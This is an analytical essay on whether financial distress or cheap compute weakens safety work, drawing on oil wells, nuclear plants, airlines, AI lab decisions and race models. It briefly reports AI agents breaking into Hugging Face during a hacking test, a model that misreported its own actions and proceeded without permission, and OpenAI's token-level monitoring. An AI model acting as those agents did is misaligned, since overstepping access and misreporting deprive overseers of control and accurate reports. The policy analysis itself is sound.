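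Owners can also escape such costs by selling. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied sales of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that about 8 percent of wells changed operators in a typical year, and that low-value wells tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar idle wells that had not been sold.

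A small company with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer, which can explain some of these sales but not why wells that had already stopped producing stayed unsealed. A large company that sells such a well to a small one may mostly be avoiding paying to seal it, although the wells it chooses to sell may also be the hardest to seal.

### Nuclear plants that became safer

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and critics expected them to spend less on safety.

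*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold, before and after the sale, with reactors that utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes and fires, received fewer serious enforcement actions, and exposed their workers to less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor often cannot run. Most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the plant, so an operating reactor earns far more than it costs to run. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $30 on each megawatt-hour after running costs (illustrative figures). A ten-day shutdown costs its owner $7.2 million. If a $3 million repair removes a 50 percent chance of such a shutdown, the owner avoids an expected loss of $3.6 million and so makes the repair. Under the old rules, customers would have paid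 much of the cost of the shutdown.

If electricity is so cheap that the reactor earns only $5 per megawatt-hour, the same repair saves $0.6 million, and the owner is better off taking the risk. Hausman (2014), summarizing the research for a London School of Economics blog, warns that the results may not hold for plants about to close, whose owners might forgo some repairs. The results also depend on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can directly measure whether the risk of one went down.

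Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis and corrected what they considered errors in its data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement in unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The improvement is therefore in doubt, but neither study found that safety got worse.

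The new owners faced more risk than the utilities had, but they were making large profits, so this is not a case of distress either. The nuclear case shows that a company under pressure to earn more can keep a dangerous plant safe if accidents interrupt its income and a strict regulator is watching, but it gives little guidance on a company that is running out of money.

### Why the results differ

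The effect of financial distress on safety depends largely on whether safety helps a company earn money soon. A reactor owner loses income within hours of an unplanned shutdown, so it has an immediate financial reason to prevent one. An oil company that seals an old well spends up to $180,000 and gets nothing back. Most airline and factory safety falls between these extremes. Maintenance prevents costly breakdowns as well as injuries, but a company can often cut it for a year without an accident.

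The delay matters because a company in distress may not exist by the time the costs arrive. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, injuries were still higher two years after debt rose. A manager with a loan payment due soon has little reason to worry about injuries two years later.

Customers can punish a company only for problems they can see, and most companies' safety is largely hidden from them. At Rose's rate of 3.42 accidents per million departures, an airline with 100,000 departures a year has an accident about once every three years. The extra risk from a lower margin adds about one accident every 40 years, which no passenger could detect from the airline's record. The empty supermarket shelves suggest that a company that badly needs cash may accept even a problem its customers can see.

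Inspectors can notice safety cuts long before customers do. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may show no clear effect of finances on safety because the Federal Aviation Administration supervises them more closely, although they may also find it easier to borrow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by keeping its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant. Inspection works less well where companies can save money on things no rule covers, as may have happened in Filer and Golbe's sample.

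Insurance makes a company pay in advance for the harm an accident might cause. In the earlier example, an insurer covering $500 million of harm to the neighbours would have to charge the chemical company at least $100 million without the upgrade, but almost nothing with it. The company would either install the upgrade or close, and Texas producers responded in both ways. But this works only if insurers can judge the risk, as they could for oil wells because they had years of records.

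Among ordinary companies, the measured effects of more debt or less cash on safety are mostly below 15 percent. These are averages over companies that were mostly far from bankruptcy, so they may understate what happens in severe distress. They also come from common accidents and defects, so they give little information about disasters that have never happened.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

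The AI companies with the heaviest debts are mostly neoclouds, which don't decide how carefully a model is trained or tested. Frontier labs make those decisions, and the independent ones have raised much of their money from investors rather than lenders. But these labs' long-term compute contracts can have the same effect as debt. If a lab must pay a cloud company billions before its shareholders get anything, some of the benefit of keeping the lab healthy goes to the cloud company, just as some of the benefit of the upgrade went to the chemical company's lenders.

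Reliability brings in revenue for AI developers, as it does for reactor owners. Business customers want models that follow instructions, protect data and do not delete their files, and they can leave within weeks if a model fails at these things. A lab short of money therefore has good reason to keep funding work on this kind of reliability.

Other safety work, like sealing an old well, may not bring in any customers. Examples include research on whether a future model might deceive its developers and tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a lab cuts this work, users may not notice for years. The tests can even cost the lab revenue, since a bad result may delay a release.

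Frontier AI labs face much weaker outside inspection than nuclear plants do. No public agency has inspectors permanently inside them, and outside evaluators depend largely on what the companies agree to show them. The companies can also limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. But there are only a few frontier labs, and governments, journalists and researchers watch them closely, as they do the largest airlines. A small developer that adapts a freely available model on cheap chips gets far less attention.

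Insurance does not yet do for AI what it did for Texas oil. Insurers have no long record of serious AI accidents to base prices on, and the worst harms researchers worry about would exceed any company's assets. Large labs still have more to lose than a small oil producer. A lab worth $500 billion has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it, but if its value falls to $20 billion, its owners have 96 percent less at stake. A fall in share prices could therefore weaken a lab's incentive to be careful, even if it has no debt and there is no surplus of chips.

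Based on the results of Madsen and of Caskey and Ozel, some labs that look fairly healthy may need watching. A lab that is one successful release away from its next round of funding has more to gain from skipping a month of tests than one that investors have already given up on. A lab that expects to close or be sold is more like the reactor about to shut down. Its managers have little reason to pay for safety work that will benefit only the next owner.

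## Safety work at AI companies when money is short

AI companies have already had to choose between safety work and other uses of their money and chips, though few were close to failing at the time. These choices are more direct evidence than what we know from oil wells or airlines, but the companies publish little about what safety costs them.

### What safety work costs

Safety work at an AI developer takes staff, compute and time. Staff numbers sometimes become public when a team closes. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems smarter than people, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024. That was about 3 percent of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed six months earlier, although other teams also worked on safety.

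In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine what the model did. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

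OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring uses compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. It did not reveal how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At 20 percent, a lab that spends $20 billion a year on compute would spend $400 million on monitoring if it monitored a tenth of its compute, and $1.6 billion if it monitored 40 percent.

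Delays can cost more than staff or compute. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By comparison, a hypothetical lab with sales of $50 billion a year and a new model that would raise them by 10 percent would lose about $417 million in sales for each month of delay.

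Labs would do some safety work even if they cared only about profit. Filters that block misuse help a lab avoid lawsuits, and monitoring protects its computers from its own AI agents. The Superalignment team's research had no such return, because it concerned systems that did not exist yet.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to add its GPT-6.1 Astra model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped the release. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission or use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head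 of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI had reason to expect a new model to bring in money. It had released GPT-6 in September, and its revenue in the third quarter was nearly 50 percent higher than in the second, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The company expected annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of December, but it stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, about 20 percent below plan.

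A shortfall of 20 percent implies that OpenAI had expected annualized revenue of about $62.5 billion by the end of November, or roughly $1 billion more a month than it was getting. If the gap opened steadily over two months, the company missed out on about $1 billion in total. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 can explain only part of the shortfall. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes the shortfall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released seven weeks after dropping GPT-6.1. Google and Anthropic were also winning customers. The $70 billion forecast became public in October, so it may already have excluded the dropped model.

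The decision may also have kept OpenAI from losing some sales. A business that lets an AI agent change its software wants to know what the agent did, so both of GPT-6.1's faults were commercial problems as well as safety problems. The case is good evidence that a lab will give up a launch for safety when the problem would also bother customers, but weaker evidence that it would do so for problems customers would never notice.

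OpenAI was also not short of money when it made the decision. It had just finished an excellent quarter, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Conditions have since worsened. The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it planned at the start of the year. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. If another model fails its tests in 2027, holding it back will be harder, especially since OpenAI plans to go public that year. Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that investors would probably have reacted strongly to the August pause if OpenAI had been listed.

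Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, did not join that pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, but it was about to sell shares, so it also had a financial reason to think so.

### Which teams went in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

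Technology companies laid off hundreds of thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, after interest rates rose and pandemic-era growth ended. Several closed teams that worked on AI ethics or on trust and safety (protecting users from abuse, fraud and harmful content). Only a few published enough figures to compare these cuts with their overall layoffs.

| Company and period | Cut in all staff | Cut in safety or ethics staff |
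|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | about 50% | about 15% of trust and safety; all but one of the AI ethics team |
| Twitter, October 2022 to spring 2023 | about 80% | about 30% of trust and safety, contractors included; about 80% of its engineers |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | under 5% | all 7 people left on one ethics team |

Twitter was the company in real financial trouble. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt, which cost the company more than $1 billion a year in interest. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, gave the 15 percent figure the day after the first layoffs. The company gave the later safety figures to Australia's online safety regulator. They include contractors, while Musk's figure for all staff apparently does not, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

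In its first round of cuts, Twitter largely spared the people who kept abuse off the site and got rid of almost everyone who studied whether its algorithms were fair. Advertisers care about keeping abuse off the site. But the company soon cut many more moderators and most of its safety engineers. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The safety cuts were not the only cause, but they probably did not help.

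Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left only seven. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it was investing more in such work overall. The company was highly profitable and could easily have paid for seven jobs, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the cut.

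### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got anything close to that. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between revisions.

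Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One person said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of the compute coming in the last year.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's compute would have become small, because the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that amount tripled each year, about as fast as its compute spending has grown. Over four years it would use 4,000 units. On the most generous reading, the team would get 20 units a year, or 2 percent of the total. At 5 units a year, it would get 0.5 percent.

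The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one person told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones.

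Office politics may have contributed. Five of the people Kahn interviewed said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and then lost influence when Altman returned. Another said the problems had begun earlier.

OpenAI broke its promise while it was growing quickly and investors were eager to fund it, so financial distress was not the cause. Chips were scarce, and any chip the team used could have served customers or trained the next product instead. Cheap chips would have made the promise easier to keep, but outsiders have little reason to trust a lab in a bust if it broke a promise when it was rich.

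OpenAI has closed other teams since then. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Closing a team is weaker evidence than refusing it chips, because the company may move the team's members to similar work elsewhere.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk with chatbots that played friends, romantic partners or fictional characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Investors once valued it at over $1 billion. In 2024, Google hired its founders and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, mainly to license the company's technology and buy out its investors.

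In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said that one of its chatbots had drawn him into an intense relationship and contributed to his death. Other families sued too, including some whose children had died. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases.

The company added most of its known safeguards after the first death. It began directing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The last step removed some of its most devoted users.

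Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. One of its most valuable remaining assets was its record of what users had told its chatbots, often about their health, families and love lives. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general of American states and territories had objected to a sale of these chats.

In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The service will keep running. Adult users' data, including their conversations, will move to the buyer, but the company will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The filters and age checks will depend on the buyer's policies and any conditions the court imposes.

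The $32 million price is about 3 percent of a $1 billion valuation. Anyone still suing the company has to share what it can pay with the other creditors. If creditors of equal rank were owed $200 million (an illustrative figure) and split the whole $32 million, each would get 16 cents on the dollar. Families had also sued Google, so they could seek money from it too, but someone harmed by a small developer with no rich partner would not have that option.

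The deaths that led to the lawsuits came before the bankruptcy, and the safeguards became stricter as the company's troubles grew, so this case does not establish that a shortage of money made the chatbots less safe. It is better evidence of what happens after a bankruptcy, when the owner that made promises to users no longer exists and its creditors need a sale.

### Donors who own AI shares

Many AI safety researchers work at universities and non-profits. Donors pay for much of their work, and some of the largest donors hold AI shares. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (now Meta). Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so a large part of future safety funding may depend on Anthropic's share price.

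Suppose a donor has $10 billion, 70 percent of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 percent each year. If AI shares halve, the fortune drops to $6.5 billion and yearly giving drops from $500 million to $325 million. If the donor has already promised $300 million of each year's giving to existing projects, the money for new grants falls from $200 million to $25 million. A new organisation could lose almost all its funding even though the donor lost only about a third of the fortune. The donor's other investments would probably fall too, deepening the cut.

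The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a severe example of this. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had set up the Future Fund, which by that September had committed about $160 million to projects on AI safety, pandemics and other subjects. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million it had already received, and FTX's bankruptcy estate investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety.

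Other funders could not easily fill the gap. Meta's shares fell by 64 percent in 2022, and Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the programmes that covered AI risk while it decided how to respond. FTX failed because of fraud, so a fall in AI shares would not have exactly the same effects. An honest donor who loses half a fortune can still pay the grants they promised, and nobody would ask recipients to return earlier grants.

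A lab that raises money in advance is much safer in a crash than a research group waiting for next year's grant. Besides making grants, FTX became a major shareholder in Anthropic in 2022, buying shares for $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy barely affected Anthropic's work, because Anthropic had already received the money and the shares carried no votes. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. By September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, about ten times the valuation implied by the estate's sales.

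Some donors deliberately hold AI shares because the shares should rise if AI advances faster than expected, which is when safety research is most urgent. If AI disappoints, the donors lose money when the danger is lower. This strategy works if shares crash because the technology fails, but not in an overbuild, where shares can collapse while AI models keep improving. Owning the shares also gives donors a reason to oppose restrictions on AI companies. Selling would remove both problems, but a donor who sold early might have far less to give if AI became very valuable.

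### Whether a crash could help safety

Some campaigners hope for a crash. "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI", a post in the series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (Remmelt, 2025), argues that executives with less money and attention would struggle to resist restrictions, while journalists and the public would turn against them. But Remmelt (2025) writes in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that existing safety groups are badly placed to use the opportunity. They have mostly tried to advise companies and governments from within, and few have experience of building alliances with artists, workers or religious groups. People would also ridicule warnings about powerful AI just after the industry had failed to deliver it.

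A reader, Knight Lee, replied that AI companies would probably not all fail at once, that people would keep using AI, and that only investors would be outraged, though they expect some bets to fail. Remmelt answered that a leading company's failure would spread because the whole industry depends on investors believing in future profits.

Past crashes partly support Remmelt's view. The historian Margaret O'Mara pointed out in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that the Great Depression led to lasting financial regulation. In July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a strict law on company accounts. But these laws dealt with the harm the crashes had exposed, which was mostly to investors and savers. Congress did not respond to the dotcom crash by making the Internet safer. An AI crash would more likely produce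 rules on how companies borrow and report their commitments than rules on dangerous models.

An accident can improve safety more than a loss of money can. OpenAI's sales were growing fast in 2026 when it stopped some of its training because its agents had broken into another company. California and New York also passed their first safety laws for frontier developers during the boom.

A crash might still relieve the pressure to release new products, since investors would no longer reward every launch. But for a lab that depends on sales, losing investors makes the next product more important. Remmelt also thinks less commercial pressure could be dangerous, because researchers with cheap chips and no products to ship could look for new designs that need much less compute. Such designs would help safety researchers, but also anyone trying to build a more capable model.

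Cheap chips would help outside safety researchers only if rents fell by enough to make up for lost grants. Suppose a group spends $700,000 a year on staff and $300,000 on compute, and its funding falls by 40 percent. If it cuts both equally, it keeps 60 percent of its staff and has $180,000 left for compute. After a fivefold fall in rents, that would buy three times as much compute as the group had before the cut. Under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, the group would get about 24 percent more done. If rents only halved, it would get about 18 percent less done. In a credit squeeze without a surplus of chips, it would have fewer staff and less compute.

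The formula may overstate the case for cheap chips, because answering many safety questions takes more than compute. A group that wants to know whether the newest models deceive their developers needs access to those models, and only the labs can grant it.

### Which companies are most exposed

OpenAI depends more on outside money than any of its large rivals. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to the accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It expects to use another $40 billion of cash in 2027. If it can spend all $130 billion on its balance sheet, it can last about three years at that rate without raising more, so a short crash would not ruin it. A longer crash would force it to make cuts, and research is easier to cut quickly than long-term compute contracts.

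Anthropic looks stronger in late 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and on 4 December its shares traded 45 percent above the price at which it first sold them. But it also has enormous contracts for future compute, and a fall in its share price would make it harder for the company to raise money and would reduce its founders' future donations.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for safety work from other profits. Even a safety team of 1,000 people at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what Amazon or Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares, as Transformer points out, so its investors cannot force a change of plan. These companies would not have to cut safety work in a crash, but they could still choose to. Microsoft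 cut safety work in 2023 without needing to, and that November Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to new AI products.

Small developers with neither large sales nor a rich owner are the most exposed when money is short. Their safety teams, if they have any, may have only a handful of people, and losing two could end the work. Cheap chips would let some of these companies keep training models after they could no longer afford to test them properly.

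## Whether cheap compute makes racing more dangerous

Cheap chips could also change how careful the surviving developers are, because each watches its rivals. Researchers study this with race models, in which developers decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. The models are simple and their numbers are only illustrative, but they help identify which factors determine whether cheaper compute makes a race safer or more dangerous.

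### Why more rivals, and closer ones, take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

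Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only added risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose from being reckless. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50 percent and five teams choose 20 percent.

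If the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead matters instead. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader settles there. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader 80 percent safety, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 20 percent. With the smaller lead, the second team could overtake by choosing 10 percent safety, which would give it a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 1. Staying behind is just as good, because it gives the team a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

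The next table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If capability also matters much more than cutting corners, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

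The model doesn't include the price of compute, but cheaper compute could affect three of its quantities. New entrants would raise n, the number of competitors. The leader's advantage would shrink if laggards bought most of the surplus chips, and grow if the leader did. A lab that expects to go bankrupt if a rival wins would have an e, or level of enmity, close to 1, so a bust could make the race more hostile without changing who takes part.

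The value of µ depends on how much speed a team gains by dropping its precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of a frontier training run, and that the next round of demands might add another 1 percent. If that were the whole cost of safety, a lab would gain very little by skipping it, µ would be high, and the model would predict a fairly safe race. But the laws mostly require companies to test models and disclose the results, and other precautions, such as delays and monitoring, can cost far more.

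Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the same passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A reader added that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

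The decision is some evidence against the models' assumption about motives, because a lab that cared only about winning would probably not give up six weeks of a lead measured in months. But Anthropic was selling more than OpenAI at the time, and better security also protects its most valuable property. It is less clear that a lab in second place, or one short of cash, would do the same.

### Putting a price on compute

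Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race model in which developers buy their compute. Each developer buys an amount Xp to improve its model's performance and an amount Xs to make it safe. Performance p and safety s are then

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. Safety s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so the probability of no disaster is s / (1 + s). For example, odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance of no disaster.

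The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 0.5, doubling performance cuts the odds of safety by 29 percent unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 2, it cuts them by 75 percent. θ can also be negative when customers will only buy a product that is both good and safe, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

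A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance:

q = p / (sum of all developers' p).

Let σ be the probability that there is no disaster, d the cost of a disaster to each developer, and r the price of a unit of compute. The developer's expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp).

The first term is the prize, which is worth 1 and goes to the winner only if nobody causes a disaster. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, so σ is the product of each developer's chance of being safe. Another version assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

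To see what cheaper compute does, put the first equation into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both purchases by c, the safety odds change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ).

With c greater than 1, the odds improve if α is greater than θβ and worsen if it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found that the equilibrium follows the same rule. When developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if

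θ > α / β.

The paper's introduction seems to state this condition backwards. The version given here matches the paper's equations, its formal claim and Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*.

The table shows a developer's chance of causing no disaster after it multiplies both kinds of compute by two or by five. The developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, and α = β = 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles either output.

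| θ | At the start | Twice the compute | Five times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 86.4% | 80.1% |

Developers need not increase both purchases equally, though. Solving the model for two identical developers who start from the same odds, with d = 0, gives smaller changes in the chance of safety when the price of compute halves. At θ = 2, each developer buys 2.2 times as much safety compute but only 1.7 times as much performance compute, and its chance of safety falls to 88.5 percent instead of 86.4. At θ = 0.5, safety compute grows by less than performance compute, and the chance of safety rises to 91.0 percent instead of 91.5. In both cases the developers partly offset the change, because preventing a disaster is worth more to them when one becomes more likely, and they can put more into winning when one becomes less likely.

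The rule has no general proof. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that the rule held each time. They call such results "robust observations" about the model.

### When one buyer gets most of the cheap chips

A bust favours buyers with cash, so a well-funded lab would in effect pay less for compute than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues modelled this as a subsidy to one developer.

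They found that as long as d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Its rivals can then hardly compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. But when θ is not too low, a moderate subsidy makes the outcome less safe, and safety improves only when the subsidy becomes very large. According to Jensen's summary, a small advantage can be especially bad because the laggards may then try to catch up by trading safety for performance.

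Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute and use 25 for safety and 75 for performance, with θ = 2 and odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster. One of them then gets ten times as much compute. If it increases both uses tenfold, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 76 percent, but its chance of causing no disaster falls from 90 to 74 percent. If it instead triples its performance compute to 225 units and puts the other 775 into safety, its chance of winning is 63 percent and its chance of causing no disaster is 94 percent. A developer with much more compute than its rival could therefore be both ahead and safer than before. It will choose this if it stands to lose a lot from a disaster and its rivals are no longer close.

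Surplus chips are unlikely to create such a large lead. In the earlier example of a fivefold fall in rents, a lab that kept its whole budget ended up with only 35 percent of the compute in use. With β = 0.5, a rival with a fifth of the leader's performance compute still reaches 45 percent of the leader's performance and has a 31 percent chance of winning. The leader would need about 361 times the rival's performance compute to cut that chance to 5 percent. A buyer with plenty of cash would more likely gain the moderate lead that Jensen and colleagues found dangerous.

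The effect also depends on which lab gets the cheap compute. They found that if only the winner can cause a disaster, giving cheap compute to the more productive developer is safer than giving it to a less productive one, unless θ is below −1. If every developer can cause a disaster, this is true only when θ is high enough. At the highest values of θ, subsidising nobody is safest. An auction that sends chips to the front-runner may therefore do less harm than one that helps the second-placed lab catch up.

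Cheap compute does not always make the race safer when the most careful lab buys it. In one version of the model, the developers disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the developer who thinks safety is hard, provided the rival thinks it is nearly trivial. When their views are closer, helping the careful developer can backfire, because the rival cuts back on safety to keep up. The careful developer would give up less safety if it were the one behind.

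### What the price model leaves out

The model fixes the number of developers in the race, so it can't show how a bust would change that number. Cheap chips might bring in a new developer, which would add another source of risk, while bankruptcies would remove some of the existing sources.

Developers in the model also have no debts and can buy as much compute as they find worthwhile. A lab that has run out of money can't buy more compute, however cheap the chips are. By the model's logic, an indebted lab would also spend less on safety, because its owners would share the losses from a disaster with its lenders.

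The model also holds the prize fixed, although a bust would probably change what investors and labs expect to win. When d = 0, developers' choices depend on the price of compute relative to the prize, so halving the prize has the same effect as doubling the price of compute. If rents and the expected prize both halve, developers buy the same amounts of compute as before, and safety does not change. If an overbuild halves rents while labs still expect to win just as much, they buy more. The effect of a chip surplus on a race could therefore depend on whether expectations for AI collapse along with rents. If a disaster has a cost that does not shrink with the prize, a smaller prize also makes developers more careful, because that cost is larger relative to what they could win.

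Jensen and colleagues mention another limitation that matters for their hopeful result about one dominant buyer. A developer that wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake may keep spending on performance after its rivals have given up.

The model also leaves out time, since each developer makes one choice and can buy all the safety it wants at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats safety as knowledge that takes months to build up. The period it models runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and lasts 18 months when labs race. In this model, how fast a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its compute that it gives to safety, so doubling its total compute without changing that share doesn't speed up the learning.

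In the model, doubling every lab's compute would shorten the 18 months to about 14.4. Safety researchers would have less time to learn, so near the end of the period each source of danger would be about 37 percent larger than with the full 18 months. But developers would be exposed to the danger for less time. These figures depend on assumptions about safety research, including that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated compute. If AI agents come to do most safety research, more chips could speed it up greatly.

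### How to find out whether safety keeps up

Whether cheaper compute helps in the price model depends on whether θ is above or below α / β, and nobody has a good estimate. One way to get one would be to train models of several sizes by the same method and give each of them several different amounts of safety training. Researchers would then test how often each model does something dangerous and fit

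ln s = constant + α × ln Xs − θβ × ln Xp.

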